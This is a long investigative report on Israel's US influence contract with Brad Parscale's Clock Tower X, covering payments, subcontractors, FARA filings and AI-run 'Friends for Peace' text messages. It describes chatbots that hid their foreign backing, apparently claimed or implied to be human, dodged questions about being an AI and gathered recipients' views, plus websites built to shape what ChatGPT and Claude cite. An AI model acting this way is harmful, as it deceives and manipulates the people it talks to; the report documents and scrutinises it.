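# Israel's $45 Million Influence Campaign in the United States and the Wall Street Journal Investigation of It

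## What the Wall Street Journal reported

In 2025 and 2026 the Israeli government hired American firms to improve its standing with the American public. The largest contract, worth more than $45 million, went to Clock Tower X, the company of Brad Parscale, who managed Donald Trump's 2020 presidential campaign. Clock Tower X paid for AI-written text messages, built websites for chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude to find and cite, and bought advertising from Salem Media, a conservative Christian media company. Other contractors courted churchgoers and social media influencers. The Wall Street Journal described the whole effort in an investigation published on 18 July 2026. Other outlets had been reporting parts of it for ten months by then, largely from papers that the contractors must file with the US Justice Department.

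### The findings

Maggie Severns, Josh Dawsey and Natalie Andrews wrote the Journal's article. According to The Jerusalem Post, the Journal counted at least $50 million for all the American firms together. The article's other figure, more than $45 million, is the value of Parscale's contract alone. The monthly fees under that contract run to the end of October 2026, so The Jerusalem Post overstated the payments when it wrote in July that Parscale "was paid" the full amount.

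Ynet, which has the fullest account in English, reports that the texts went to millions of phones over several months. The senders gave their names as Emma, Sarah or John and said they belonged to a group called Friends for Peace, which does not seem to exist as a nonprofit or a company. SparkFire, a firm that sells AI-run text conversations, managed the messages and had received $6.5 million for the work by mid-May. A Russian-language summary, NEWSru.co.il's *WSJ* (2026), adds that recipients could not always tell from the messages that the Israeli government was paying for them.

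Parscale is both a contractor for Israel and the chief strategy officer of Salem Media. His first contract with Israel provided for "integration of narrative messaging into Salem Media Network properties". He and Salem told the Journal that they do not pay hosts to say anything specific about Israel, and that the money went to online advertising, which totaled a little over $500,000.

Reports of the Journal's article disagree about what it found on the chatbot websites. Ynet, in a passage about ChatGPT and Claude, says "AI bots" sometimes shared links to Allyvia.org, a site about the US-Israel alliance that Parscale's team built. The Jerusalem Post says the bots were Parscale's own, which write the campaign's text messages. Recipients of the texts had described this since February, so the finding would be new only if Ynet is right. Reporters had previously tried and failed to get ChatGPT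 and its rivals to cite the sites. According to NEWSru.co.il's summary, the Journal noted that the method's effectiveness is still unproven.

The Journal reported that Israel had hired at least six firms in a year, and that at least three dozen people had newly registered as its agents. One of the firms, Show Faith by Works, planned to reach megachurch attendees and Christian students by geofencing, which means sending advertisements to phones that enter a marked area. Another belongs to Yoav Davis, founder of the Instagram page Jews of NY, whom the Journal cited as an example of Israel's efforts on the American left. Nick Cleveland-Stout, who studies foreign influence at the Quincy Institute for Responsible Statecraft, told the Journal that Israel was on course to spend more than any other country on influence work disclosed to the US government.

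The Journal also compared Parscale's contract with those of other Trump advisers who have worked for Saudi Arabia, India or Qatar, typically for tens of thousands of dollars a month. Parscale's contract is larger, but the amounts aren't directly comparable because a lobbyist's fee pays mostly for the lobbyist, while Parscale's firm passes most of its money on to other companies for advertising, polling and text messages.

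### The people and firms

Parscale made his name in digital advertising. He was Trump's senior adviser for data and digital operations in 2016 and then ran the 2020 campaign for more than two years, until Bill Stepien replaced him, according to Axios' *Former Trump campaign manager registers to advocate for Israel*. Some reports overstate his 2016 role; Ynet's *Israel hired Trump’s former digital guru to sway MAGA over Iran deal* (2026) calls him the chief of that campaign. His interest in AI predates the Israeli contract. Fortune (2024) described a promotional video in which he promised AI technology that would replace polling. The Journal reported that he is no longer in regular contact with the president but has ties to the Trump family.

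Clock Tower X is a limited liability company in Medina, Ohio, that Parscale formed in the summer of 2025, shortly before the contract. In May 2026, 14 of the 18 people on its team worked for Convergence Media, a firm led by the Republican strategist Mike Shields.

Israel pays Clock Tower X through Havas Media Germany, the Frankfurt branch of a French advertising group, so the U.S. Department of Justice lists the client as "State of Israel via Havas Media Germany GmbH". In most of the American contracts, Havas acts for LaPam, the Israel Government Advertising Agency, which buys publicity for Israeli ministries. Everything PR News, a trade publication, describes this as the usual route for the firms Israel has hired. The Jerusalem Post reported that one of these firms, Piro, has an agreement with Havas, acting for LaPam, and that a July 2026 work order was for an information project on behalf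 of Israel's Foreign Ministry.

The Foreign Ministry is also Parscale's customer. His contact is Eran Shayovich, the ministry's chief of staff, and the work is part of a programme called "project 545", whose stated aim is to amplify Israel's strategic communication and public diplomacy. In its June filing in the United States, Clock Tower X (2026) gave a narrower purpose, a nationwide campaign "to combat anti-Semitism". But the texts and websites dealt largely with other subjects, including the war with Iran and the value of the alliance to Americans.

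### The disclosure law

The Foreign Agents Registration Act (FARA), a 1938 US law, requires people who do political or publicity work in the United States for a foreign principal (a foreign government, party, company or person) to register with the Justice Department and disclose what they do. Political work includes any attempt to influence a section of the American public on US policy or on the interests of a foreign government. An agent must register within ten days of taking on the work and before starting it. The agent must then file its contracts, accounts of money received and spent, and copies of whatever it distributes to the public, which FARA calls "informational materials". The department publishes these filings online. The materials must also carry a "conspicuous statement" saying who distributes them and for whom. Registering is not an admission of wrongdoing. Every employee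 who works for the foreign client must also file, unless the work is clerical or similar. One of the July filings from Clock Tower X (2026) is for a graphic designer, so "dozens of foreign agents" can include people who are not lobbyists.

### Public diplomacy, or hasbara

Public diplomacy is a government's effort to win over the people of another country, rather than its officials. Israelis call theirs *hasbara*, Hebrew for "explanation". According to The Times of Israel's *Israel just quintupled its PR budget to $730 million*, the word is now used on social media to dismiss any advocacy on Israel's behalf. The budget grew quickly as American opinion of Israel fell. In 2025 the Foreign Ministry received an extra $150 million for public diplomacy, more than 20 times the usual amount, and for 2026 the government set aside about $730 million. That money is for work worldwide, and Parscale's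 contract is a small part of it. A Quincy Institute paper puts the total since the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023 at $1 billion or more. It lists spending in the United States on lobbying firms, influencers, advertisements, trips to Israel for journalists and pastors, and attempts to change what AI systems produce.

### How the story came out

Parscale registered on 18 September 2025. The Quincy Institute, which argues for a less interventionist American foreign policy, first reported the contract, then worth $6 million, and Axios covered it the same month. Clock Tower X agreed to aim at least 80 percent of its content at Gen Z, to reach 50 million impressions a month (an impression is one showing of a post or advertisement on a screen), and to set up websites that would deliver "GPT framing results", which Axios took to mean new material for AI models to train on. In October, Sludge's *Israel’s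 New U.S. Influence Campaigns Target TikTok, Churches, and ChatGPT* (2025) grouped the firm with two others, all formed that summer and working through Havas. On 26 December, Clock Tower X filed an increase in the contract's value to $9 million. The journalist Jack Poulson reported the increase in *Israel expanded propaganda contract with Trump's former campaign manager* and identified at least nine brand names under which the firm was publishing.

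None of those reports covered the text messages. Responsible Statecraft, the Quincy Institute's online magazine, first reported them on 9 February 2026 in *Mysterious 'peace' groups are sending Americans pro-Israel texts*. Its reporters had collected dozens of examples from four phone numbers. They had to infer who was behind the messages, but they had good evidence. The senders repeatedly directed people to websites and videos that Clock Tower X had made, and one sender acknowledged the firm's support "on behalf of the State of Israel". Parscale did not respond to the magazine.

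In March, the Washington Examiner's *Israel funds front websites in attempt to push ChatGPT* counted 11 of the websites. Parscale confirmed to the paper that he was using them to influence search engines and chatbots, but said "You didn't 'uncover' anything," since his FARA filings disclosed it all. On 3 April, Shaw (2026), in *How Trump's Former Digital Guru Is Shaping AI Narratives About Iran*, written for Sludge, showed that the sites had begun publishing a coordinated series of articles on the Iran war within days of the first US and Israeli strikes at the end of February. Axios' *Trump alum helps Israel mount AI influence campaign* (2026) explained the technique on 25 April. Market Brew, a company in which Parscale's firm invests, had built an imitation AI platform and tested whether it would pick up the pages. Axios also mentioned that Parscale's team was running a text campaign, confirming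 what Responsible Statecraft had inferred in February.

Clock Tower X filed a supplemental statement on 18 May. Ten days later, *Ex-Trump Campaign Chief Funneled Millions of Israeli Government Money* (Cleveland-Stout and Sweet, 2026) drew on a new filing to report where the money had gone. The Intercept published the article jointly with Responsible Statecraft, which titled it *Trump pal funneled millions of Israeli gov't cash into US media*. The article reported that Clock Tower X had received over $15 million and passed on $13 million. It also named SparkFire as the company behind the texts and gave the sum spent on advertising with Salem.

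On 7 June Clock Tower X filed a new agreement with Havas at $4.5 million a month, three times the original rate. The change seems to have attracted little notice, and when Time magazine published an investigation five weeks later, it still put the payments at about $1.5 million a month. Time's article appeared on 13 or 14 July; Washington Examiner's *Brad Parscale pushes back on Vance’s claim of Israeli influence campaign* dates it to the Monday, and Ynet reported on it late on the Tuesday. The article was about influencers, and Common Dreams quotes its account of how conservative influencers received suggested wording for their posts in private group chats and were paid according to how widely the posts spread. A Trump official told Time that Parscale was suspected of also being behind attacks on the president's deal with Iran, which Parscale denied. Vice President JD Vance took up the charge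 on Joe Rogan's podcast that week, so the campaign was already a political story when the Journal published on Saturday 18 July.

### What the Journal added

Responsible Statecraft, Sludge and The Intercept had already reported much of what was in the article, including the texts, the websites, the clause on Salem and the payments to SparkFire. Cleveland-Stout, whom the Journal quoted as an expert, had reported some of it himself.

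The most visible addition was the new total. It came from a contract that had been public for six weeks, but earlier coverage had used $6 million, $9 million or a monthly rate. The Journal also got comments from people who had ignored smaller outlets. Parscale told it that one aim of the effort was to learn what worries people most about Israel, counter those worries, and report the responses to the Israeli government. The conversations therefore serve to gather opinion for a foreign state as well as to change it. SparkFire, which had not answered The Intercept, said that human staff take part throughout the conversations. The Journal traced the deal back to late 2024, when Parscale flew to Israel and told officials that the companies he had built and invested in were probably the biggest force outside Fox News against misinformation and hatred of Jews. Calcalist's *Israel’s new influence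 campaign brings AI into the battle for American opinion* and other Israeli outlets carried the findings to readers without a Journal subscription.

Later coverage, such as WBUR's August interview with Severns, *Israel is trying to sway American sentiments through AI-written text messages* (2026), tended to lead with the texts. Two errors have spread along with the story. OECD's *Israel Uses AI-Generated Messages in US Influence Campaign* (2026), an AI-generated entry in a database of AI incidents, puts Israel's spending on text messages at tens of millions of dollars, but the contract also covers websites, advertising and other work, and SparkFire's share by mid-May was $6.5 million. The other error concerns the actor Chris Pratt and the basketball player Steph Curry. Show Faith by Works named them in its filings as examples of ideal spokespeople, but that does not show that anyone approached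 them, and Pratt's representative told the Journal that nobody had contacted him.

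## The contract and where the money went

Published figures for Parscale's work range from $6 million to $46.5 million, mostly because they measure different things at different dates. The client has now agreed to pay about $46.5 million over the full term of the contract. Accounts that Clock Tower X filed in May 2026 show that it had received over $15 million of that sum and paid $13 million to others.

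### The payment chain

Clock Tower X's contract is with Havas Media Germany and lists the State of Israel as the supervising entity. YAC News' *DOJ filings show Israel's $46.5m Parscale contract included a plan to manipulate* (2026) reports that the two companies signed it on 8 September 2025, ten days before Parscale registered. YAC News is a small activist outlet that drafted the article with the help of Anthropic's Claude. Sludge (2026) and the Washington Examiner date the hiring to August.

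Parscale's firm contracted with Havas from the start. Cleveland-Stout and Sweet write that Israel at first hired the firm directly, perhaps because of the forms Parscale filed when he registered. One said that he represented Israel's Foreign Ministry and another disclosed the arrangement with Havas, according to Mediaite's *Former Trump Campaign Manager Registers as Foreign Agent for Israel*.

LaPam, the government's advertising agency, is probably the intermediary between the Israeli ministry and Havas. Clock Tower X's June filing doesn't mention LaPam and refers only to Havas' "engagement by the State of Israel". But another contractor, Targeted Communications Global of Arlington, Virginia, listed its client as LaPam "through Havas Media Group USA LLC" in a form it filed with the U.S. Department of Justice (2026) on 2 July. The firm attached a price list from the same Frankfurt office that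 issues Parscale's work orders.

DanksterIntel, in *Clock Tower X LLC*, draws the same chain for Parscale's contract. The page, which belongs to the campaign group Americans For Non-Profit Transparency, shows Israel paying Havas $9 million and Havas paying the same amount to Clock Tower X. That would leave Havas nothing for its own work, so the figure for Israel's payment is probably an assumption. The reliable figures all measure what Havas pays Clock Tower X. If Havas takes a commission, the work costs Israel more than those figures suggest.

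Responsible Statecraft counts seven registered American subcontractors that Havas has hired for Israel in a year. The price list for Targeted Communications totals $9.9 million for September to December 2025. Adding Parscale's contract brings the total for two firms to over $56 million, so the Journal's figure of at least $50 million for all the subcontractors is low.

### From $6 million to $46.5 million

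The first contract was worth $6 million and ran to 31 December 2025. That is $1.5 million a month over the four months from September, which explains the rate in Time magazine's article. Sludge (2025) described the price as $6 million from Havas "plus matching funds from his firm". If that meant another $6 million from Parscale, the campaign's planned budget was twice its reported value, but Cleveland-Stout and Sweet don't mention matching funds in their account of the May filing.

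On 26 December, Clock Tower X filed an increase to $9 million, which added a $3 million advertising budget to the original lump sum, according to the Washington Examiner. That raised the average over the four months to $2.25 million a month, so Time's rate was out of date even for 2025.

It is less clear what happened in the first three months of 2026. By the time of the May filing, the firm had received over $15 million, at least $6 million more than the contract's December value. Axios reported on 25 April that Israel had paid $9 million and had recently renewed the contract. Axios may have reported the contract's December value as the amount paid, or much of the money may have arrived after its report. If the extra $6 million was for January to March, the rate in those months was about $2 million a month.

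The largest increase came in an exhibit and amendment that Clock Tower X filed on 7 June 2026. Havas's work order is dated 2 June, and Parscale signed it on 5 June. It lists seven monthly payments of $4.5 million each, from April through October, totaling $31.5 million.

Two of those seven months had already ended when Havas drew up the order, so Israel may have agreed to the higher rate some weeks earlier. That would fit Axios' report of a renewal in April. Havas seems to draw up documents late with other contractors too, since its price list for Targeted Communications is dated April 2026 but covers the last four months of 2025. Filing dates therefore don't reliably show when Israel decided to spend more.

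The June filing does not give a contract total. Adding its $31.5 million to the $15 million already received gives $46.5 million, the figure Drop Site News uses in *Israel Is Paying Millions to Train AI Chatbots*, an article on the Quincy Institute's website. The Journal's "more than $45 million" is consistent with that sum. The calculation assumes that none of the $15 million was for April or May. If Havas had already paid for April at the new rate, the total would be about $42 million.

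The evidence for about two-thirds of the contract's value is a schedule of payments, not records of money received or spent. EconoTimes' *DOJ Lists Foreign-Agent Forms for Workers Drop Site Links to Rogers* also noted on 2 November, two days after the seven months ended, that the schedule doesn't establish what anyone has spent.

### What the firm promised

For the initial $6 million, Clock Tower X agreed to make 100 original pieces of content and 5,000 variants of them each month. Responsible Statecraft reported that the targets were to aim 80 percent of the content at Generation Z and reach 50 million impressions a month across platforms including TikTok, Instagram, YouTube and podcasts. The firm also had to deliver a research report within 30 days.

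At $1.5 million a month, 50 million impressions cost $30 per thousand, with all the other work included in the price. Each showing of a post counts as an impression, so the firm could meet the target by showing posts to five million people ten times each, whether or not they paid attention. The reported terms did not require the firm to change anyone's opinion.

The June filing is much vaguer. Clock Tower X describes the agreement as "Monthly fee for services" and its own work as "Activities consistent with the registration". Havas's order lists every monthly item as "Digital Advertising" and gives no quantities. The earlier commitments may still apply, but the document doesn't specify what Israel gets for three times the original monthly price. The "Digital Advertising" label is also little help in working out where the money goes, since the largest payment in the accounts Clock Tower X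 had filed three weeks earlier was to a company that runs text conversations.

### The subcontractors

Those accounts, which Cleveland-Stout and Sweet first reported, are the best evidence of where the money went. Clock Tower X had received about $15 million and passed on $13 million of it (87 percent), nearly all to four companies. The percentages below are approximate because the reports round most of the sums.

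| Company | Payment | Share of the $13 million spent | Share of the $15 million received | Share of the $46.5 million contract |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SparkFire | $6 million to $6.5 million | 46–50% | 40–43% | 13–14% |
| Portman Road Strategies | just under $5 million | 38% | 33% | 11% |
| Salem Media Representatives | over $500,000 | 4% | 3% | 1% |
| Three Tech | just under $500,000 | 4% | 3% | 1% |
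| Others | $500,000 to $1 million | 4–8% | 3–7% | 1–2% |

The two figures for SparkFire, which ran the AI-written texts, probably describe the same payments. Cleveland-Stout and Sweet give $6 million, based on the filing of 18 May. The Journal gives $6.5 million "by mid-May", according to Ynet and Calcalist.

The texts therefore accounted for about two-fifths of the money received but about one-seventh of the contract's full value. The first share better measures their importance because the full value includes months for which no accounts had yet appeared. If SparkFire continued to receive the same share through the end of October, it would get roughly $19 million to $20 million in total. This is only a projection, and Parscale's firm could have moved the money to something else. The texts were the largest known expense of a campaign whose first contract drew attention for its Gen Z videos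 and its plans for ChatGPT.

Portman Road Strategies, Mike Shields's company, received its money for media placement, consulting, polling and advertising. Salem Media Representatives is a subsidiary of Salem Media, where Parscale is an executive. Three Tech is a software company founded in 2024. Its chief executive says it uses a team of 80 Serbian engineers.

Clock Tower X also paid Eyesover, an AI company that belongs to Parscale and shares Clock Tower X's address in Medina, Ohio. Some of the $13 million passed on therefore went to businesses in which Parscale has an interest or a job. Three Tech has ties to the same group. It is a "certified partner" of a marketing firm at the Medina address, and a Three Tech employee advertised jobs at Jackson Parker, another company in the shared office.

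Parscale and Tim Dunn, a billionaire oil executive and Trump donor, founded Jackson Parker's Florida branch in early 2025. The branch sought a communications director to keep it compliant with FARA, so it appears to have a part in the Israeli work, but Cleveland-Stout and Sweet report no payment to it. None of the companies or people in their article responded to requests for comment.

Clock Tower X had kept the remaining $2 million or so, about 13 percent of the receipts. That isn't necessarily profit, since the firm may have had its own costs or unpaid bills.

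The amount spent on influencing chatbots is unknown, but the known payments suggest it was less than the full $46.5 million, which Drop Site News describes as a contract "to try and influence artificial intelligence-powered chatbots". Three Tech and Eyesover, which may have worked on the websites, together received at most about $1.5 million by May, a tenth of receipts. Some of Portman Road's work may also have supported the websites. Cleveland-Stout and Sweet don't mention a payment to Market Brew, which built the imitation AI platform for testing the websites.

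### Mike Shields and the staff

Shields supplied most of the team and received a third of the money. He runs Convergence Media, which employed 14 of the 18 team members in May. Virginia state records show that he also runs Portman Road, which received nearly $5 million. It isn't clear whether that money pays for the Convergence staff.

Shields and Parscale have worked together for years. During Trump's first term they regularly recommended each other's services, and Parscale persuaded Republican campaigns, including Ron DeSantis's, to hire Convergence. Shields had been chief of staff at the Republican National Committee and a strategist for Kevin McCarthy, the former House speaker. According to DanksterIntel's list of documents, he was one of at least five people who registered in person for the Israeli work on 24 October 2025.

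The team has grown since the count of 18. The U.S. Department of Justice received forms from five more people in July.

Convergence also works for American candidates, and the overlap became an issue in the 2026 elections. Drop Site News linked the Michigan Senate campaign of Mike Rogers, a Republican, to two people who had filed under Clock Tower X's registration. It reported that both worked for Convergence, a vendor to the campaign. A Rogers spokesperson had told The Daily Beast that one of the two was not on the campaign's staff. EconoTimes noted that the filings connect both people to the Israeli project but don't show that Israel paid for or directed any work for Rogers.

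### Israel's public diplomacy budget

Clock Tower X's contract is very large compared with Israel's earlier publicity work in the United States. The Foreign Ministry previously had a $600,000 contract with SKDKnickerbocker, a public relations firm with links to the Democratic Party, according to Ynet's *Israel to spend over half a billion shekels*. Parscale's first contract was worth ten times as much, and the current one more than 75 times as much.

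The $45 million campaign is much smaller than Israel's worldwide budget for public diplomacy. Project 545, the programme behind Parscale's work, is named after the 545 million shekels (about $145 million) that the government allocated for 2025. Other reports appear to round this to $150 million. The 2026 budget is roughly five times as large, at about $730 million.

Clock Tower X's contract was worth $9 million in 2025, or 6 percent of that year's budget. The remaining $37.5 million, for 2026, is about 5 percent of the 2026 budget. The contract has therefore grown roughly in line with the budget, so the jump to $4.5 million a month doesn't by itself mean that Israel came to favour Parscale's methods over others. This comparison assumes that his fees come out of these budgets. That is likely for 2025, because the official who leads Project 545 is also his contact at the ministry, and it is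 a reasonable guess for 2026.

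## The AI-written text messages from "Friends for Peace"

SparkFire, which received more of Israel's money than any other known subcontractor, ran unsolicited text conversations with Americans. The messages that Responsible Statecraft collected for its February article are the fullest evidence of how these conversations went. The Journal interviewed a later recipient, and Tom Bedor, a software engineer in California, described his own exchange in *My First Encounter With a Political Spambot*.

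### How a conversation ran

Most of the documented conversations have some or all of these steps:

1. The sender gives a first name and the name of a peace group, and asks for the recipient's opinion on Israel. By the summer of 2026 some senders were asking how peace talks with Iran would affect global security.
2. The recipient replies.
3. The sender restates the reply in other words, often sympathetically, and may ask where the recipient gets their news.
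4. The sender makes a case for Israel, sometimes taking up something the recipient has said.
5. The sender adds a link to a website or video that Clock Tower X has made.

Jessica, a mother in Alabama, received her first message on the evening of 7 January 2026. The sender, "John" from Friends for Peace, wrote that the group was gathering views on Israel, asked if she had a moment to chat, and told her how to stop the texts. Jessica describes her views as America First and is skeptical of the US relationship with Israel. She wondered whether she would regret saying so, and the sender offered her a "listening ear".

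They exchanged messages over the next three days. The sender argued that the alliance is about "mutual benefit and shared interests", a natural argument for someone who wants American interests to come first. But it may have been a standard argument, since Clock Tower X makes much the same case to every visitor on its site Allyvia.

The sender's next argument did depend on what Jessica had said. When she mentioned that she got a lot of her news from X, the sender replied that networks of accounts were posing as civilians in Gaza and that much of the content was fake. The sender told her to always check her sources and gave her a link to a YouTube video from a channel called Allies for Peace. The video dismisses bombs, starvation and collapsed buildings in Gaza as "all fabricated content". Clock Tower X runs the channel for the Israeli government, but none of the messages that Responsible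 Statecraft quotes mention this.

The opening message was true but incomplete. Parscale has said that his team does report people's responses to the Israeli government, but Jessica could not tell from the message who wanted her response.

The question about news sources seems to have been standard. "Matt", from a group called Partners in Peace, asked a Christian woman named Chantel where she got her information about Gaza. She named PBS and the Guardian, among others, and explained how her father's experience as a veteran had shaped her views. Another recipient, Nate, refused to answer "Tom" until he knew where Tom got his own information. The sender directed him to Allyvia, the campaign's own website.

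"Sara" sent another person a video called "Tunnels", which Clock Tower X had edited from an episode of Joe Rogan's podcast. In it, the British commentator Douglas Murray says that anyone who enters a hospital in Gaza will find grenades or tunnel entrances. In many of the comments under the video, people say that a text message led them there.

Beth Surdut, a Jewish artist, heard from Friends for Peace in June 2026 and noticed that the sender kept rephrasing whatever she wrote, which made the replies seem mechanical. She wrote that she didn't think he was a real person, "and he tried to persuade me to think that he was", according to Ynet, which quotes her from the Journal's interview. In Jessica's exchange, as far as Responsible Statecraft reports it, the sender's only claim to be human was the name John.

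Surdut may have been sympathetic to the cause. She told the Journal that she doesn't want to talk to an AI "even if it is a cause I believe in".

Bedor tested his sender, "Emma", who had asked him about American and Israeli efforts to reach peace with Iran. He steered the conversation to polyamory, invited Emma to join his fictional household and declared his love, without success. Pretending to be a confused grandparent got a better response. When he asked directly whether he was talking to an AI language model, Emma did not answer.

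### Whether a person was writing

Megan Iorio, senior counsel at the Electronic Privacy Information Center, an American advocacy group, told Responsible Statecraft that a chatbot could have written many of the messages, but that it was difficult to know because many chatbots imitate human conversation convincingly. Some messages summarized what the recipient had written and then seemed to draw on a list of prepared questions and comments, which she said could indicate "a somewhat rudimentary chatbot". People might also have been running the chats and using a tool to select or generate their replies. Either way, she considered the chats "clearly automated or prescripted in some way" and not genuine conversations with a person.

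Iorio gave that opinion more than three months before Cleveland-Stout and Sweet identified SparkFire. Their identification of the company removes much of the uncertainty, because SparkFire sells AI-run text conversations. SparkFire told the Journal that staff are "involved throughout the conversation process" and "interact directly with recipients". The statement doesn't specify whether employees write some of the messages, approve drafts, press the send button, or take over when a conversation goes wrong.

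The Journal puts the number of messages in the millions, so staff probably wrote only a small part of the text, even if they saw all of it. At one minute per message, writing a million messages would take nearly 17,000 hours, or about eight years of full-time work for one employee. Approving a million drafts at five seconds each would take about 1,400 hours, which a small team could manage in a few months.

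Bedor reached a similar view from his own exchange. He is confident that a language model wrote Emma's messages, because they repeated phrases such as "I'm here to listen", took his absurd personas seriously, and backed away from certain subjects as commercial chatbots do. He suspects that a person was pressing "send", because some replies came within moments and others after several hours, and because he understands federal law to be stricter about unsolicited texts when the sending is automated. He calls his legal analysis amateur and says he relied heavily on a language model for it. The delays are weak evidence too, because a programmer can easily make software wait before it replies.

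Iorio could be right about the prepared lists and Bedor about the language model. A model instructed to keep to approved talking points would produce replies that were newly worded but repetitive. SparkFire could also have changed its system between Iorio's comments in the winter and Bedor's exchange, which took place after the war with Iran had begun.

None of the reporting identifies the model. If it belongs to a large AI developer, that developer has rules on political uses and could cut SparkFire off for breaking them. If SparkFire runs a freely available model on its own computers, no outside company could do that.

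The uncertainty about staff also makes it unclear whether the campaign told Surdut the truth. If an employee typed the messages insisting that the sender was real, they were true but left out a good deal. If software produced them, the campaign lied to her about the one thing she had asked. SparkFire's statement doesn't rule out either possibility.

Unlike SparkFire, one competitor that offers an AI texting agent to American campaigns tells voters they are texting with an AI, according to Campaigns & Elections' *A Startup Wants Voters to Text With an AI Agent*. The company says some people are more inclined to reply, and have longer conversations, when they know, but it calls this evidence anecdotal and has a commercial interest in the claim. Still, Surdut's reaction suggests that concealing the AI can put people off.

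### SparkFire's "flywheel" and the data it collects

SparkFire calls its main service the "flywheel". According to Cleveland-Stout and Sweet, the system first contacts people with personalized messages, then uses AI to analyze the conversation and stores the data to target further messages to the same person. A flywheel is a heavy wheel that keeps its momentum, so the name presumably refers to how each reply helps the company target the next message.

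This is a sales description, and SparkFire, which also advertises a 45 percent conversion rate, has good reason to make the system sound powerful. Nobody outside the company has shown how much of it the Israeli campaign used. In the documented conversations, the messages do respond to what people say. Cleveland-Stout and Sweet, who saw screenshots, write that the texts can appear compassionate and understanding and can refer back to earlier remarks. Jessica's sender used her mention of X within the same exchange. Showing that stored data from one conversation shapes another weeks later would require an account from someone who heard from the campaign more than once, and no such case has appeared in the reporting.

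Such a system would have plenty to store from these conversations. In three days, Jessica disclosed her political outlook, her doubts about Israel and one of her main news sources, all linked to her phone number. Chantel mentioned her father's military service. People say more to a sympathetic listener, so the friendly tone helps collect information as well as persuade.

American politicians are beginning to use the same method. NPR's *Some are raising ethical concerns about political text messages using AI* describes platforms that train bots to sound like a candidate and hold personalized conversations with thousands of voters at once. The bots collect information about what each voter wants, which the campaigns use in later messages. Voters who reply to these bots can at least tell which candidate will benefit, while people who replied to Friends for Peace usually didn't know they were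 giving their opinions to a contractor for a foreign government.

It isn't clear what data SparkFire kept from the Israeli campaign, how long it keeps that kind of data, or whether it can use what it learned for other clients. The agreement that Clock Tower X filed in June doesn't mention text messages, AI or recipients' data.

The original contract required that Israel receive "monthly updated audience segmentation and sentiment analysis" covering Gen Z and other groups. Segmentation divides the public into groups, and sentiment analysis measures how each group feels about a subject. Responsible Statecraft suggested in February that this clause could explain the texts. Parscale's later remark about reporting responses to the Israeli government makes that more likely.

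Such a report would normally contain totals for each group, with no names or phone numbers. But neither the clause nor Parscale's remark rules out transcripts or individual records. Nobody has published any of the monthly reports, so it is unknown whether Israeli officials can see what a particular American wrote.

The texts would be a poor way to measure American opinion, because only people willing to discuss Israel with a stranger would have answered, and the sender was arguing with them as they did. The texts are better suited to finding out which objections come up most often and which replies keep people talking. Israel also had polling to measure opinion, as part of Portman Road Strategies' work under the contract.

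### Scale and targeting

The texts began in November 2025, two weeks after Allies for Peace uploaded its first YouTube video and about two months after the contract started. The latest conversation with a known date is Surdut's, in June 2026. The recipients in Responsible Statecraft's examples lived in at least six states: Alabama, California, Florida, Indiana, Texas and Wisconsin. Some messages were in Spanish.

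Accounts of the Journal's article differ on whether "millions" refers to messages or recipients. Globes' *הניסוי הישראלי לשינוי דעת הקהל בארה"ב שמוערך ב־50 מיליון דולר* (2026), the Hebrew edition of the article, refers in its summary to millions of AI-generated messages, and Ynet also counts messages. Calcalist writes that millions of Americans received them, and WBUR that they reached millions of Americans' phones. There could be far fewer recipients than messages, because a conversation like Jessica's involves many messages to one person. "Millions of messages" is the safer reading because Globes published the Journal's own article under the Journal reporters' names.

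SparkFire says it can reach millions of people, but neither it nor Clock Tower X has said how many people SparkFire contacted for Israel or how many replied. The number of replies matters more for judging the campaign, because people who ignored the first text saw only a question.

A copy of the Allies for Peace channel page that Clock Tower X (2026) filed on 28 June gives a rough idea of how many people who got the texts watched a video. The channel had 839 subscribers, and "Tunnels", the video that "Sara" sent out, had 8,100 views after about five months. The texts therefore led at most about 8,100 people to watch it, and fewer if some people watched twice or found it another way.

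The page gives view counts for 24 of the channel's 61 videos. Six of them, including "Tunnels", had between 5,500 and 12,000 views, and the other 18 had fewer than 150 each. The campaign was evidently promoting only a few videos, though it could have done so through advertisements or emails as well as texts. The figures don't include people who followed a link to Allyvia instead.

All the phone numbers that Responsible Statecraft identified used Voice over IP, which sends texts over the internet instead of through a phone carrier. Many ordinary businesses use it, but so do scammers, according to a Georgetown Law brief that the magazine cites, because it lets them send large numbers of texts through online systems. Some recipients thought the messages were scams, and the top comment on "Tunnels" was from someone who "got this from a scam text too".

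How the campaign got people's phone numbers is unknown. Iorio suggested that it could be buying lists from data brokers, companies that sort people into categories and sell their details to marketers. Some people may instead have signed up through Clock Tower X's websites. By May, three of the sites linked to mobile terms and conditions, which companies often publish when they run texting programs. But none of the recipients in the reporting describe signing up.

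Many of the people Responsible Statecraft heard from were skeptical of Israel, and the campaign may have chosen them for that reason. But they are an unreliable sample, because people who dislike Israel are more likely to be angered by a pro-Israel text and to send it to a magazine critical of the U.S.-Israel alliance. Some of the magazine's examples were not skeptics, and Surdut doesn't seem to have been one. If the campaign did have a list of people with doubts about Israel, the list was imprecise. The campaign could also have texted widely and learned people's views from their replies.

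### The search for the organization

The senders first called their group Partners in Peace, already the name of a partnership between the Nobel Peace Center and the National Collegiate Honors Council, an American association for university honors programs. Some recipients thought the texts came from the council, which received an influx of calls and told Responsible Statecraft that it had nothing to do with the messages. In mid-December the senders switched to Friends for Peace. The confusion is a plausible reason for the change, but no one from the campaign has confirmed it. In one conversation the sender admitted that they "use different names".

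Responsible Statecraft looked for organizations with either name that matched the senders' description and found none. The Journal couldn't find any such organization called Friends for Peace either. Surdut couldn't find a website for the group, and Bedor couldn't find any trace of it online. When the Journal asked Parscale whether it was a real organization, he replied, "What do you define as a real organization?"

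His own firm's filings suggest that Friends for Peace is a brand name for the firm's network of websites, and that the texts are another part of that network. One of Clock Tower X's websites, FactSignal, disputes reports of famine in Gaza. On a copy of the site that Clock Tower X (2026) filed on 29 May, the words "Friends for Peace" appear at the foot of the page, apparently as a heading for links to eight of the firm's other sites, with Allyvia first. The name also appears on an earlier copy that Clock Tower X (2026) filed on 26 March.

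That is a more direct link than Responsible Statecraft had in February. It also means the name was in the Justice Department's public files almost four months before Parscale answered the Journal. A recipient who searched the web for "Friends for Peace" would have been unlikely to find it there.

### When the senders disclosed Israel's backing

Clock Tower X has a standard label for its materials that identifies the firm by name as acting on behalf of the State of Israel and refers readers to the Justice Department. The label was much easier to find on the websites and in the firm's emails than in the texts.

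| Message or page | What it showed about the backer | Source |
|---|---|---|
| First text to Jessica, January 2026 | The name Friends for Peace | Responsible Statecraft |
| One text conversation, recipient not named | Support from Clock Tower X on behalf of Israel | Responsible Statecraft |
| Emma's answer when Bedor asked who she was | The name Friends for Peace and a link to Allyvia | Bedor |
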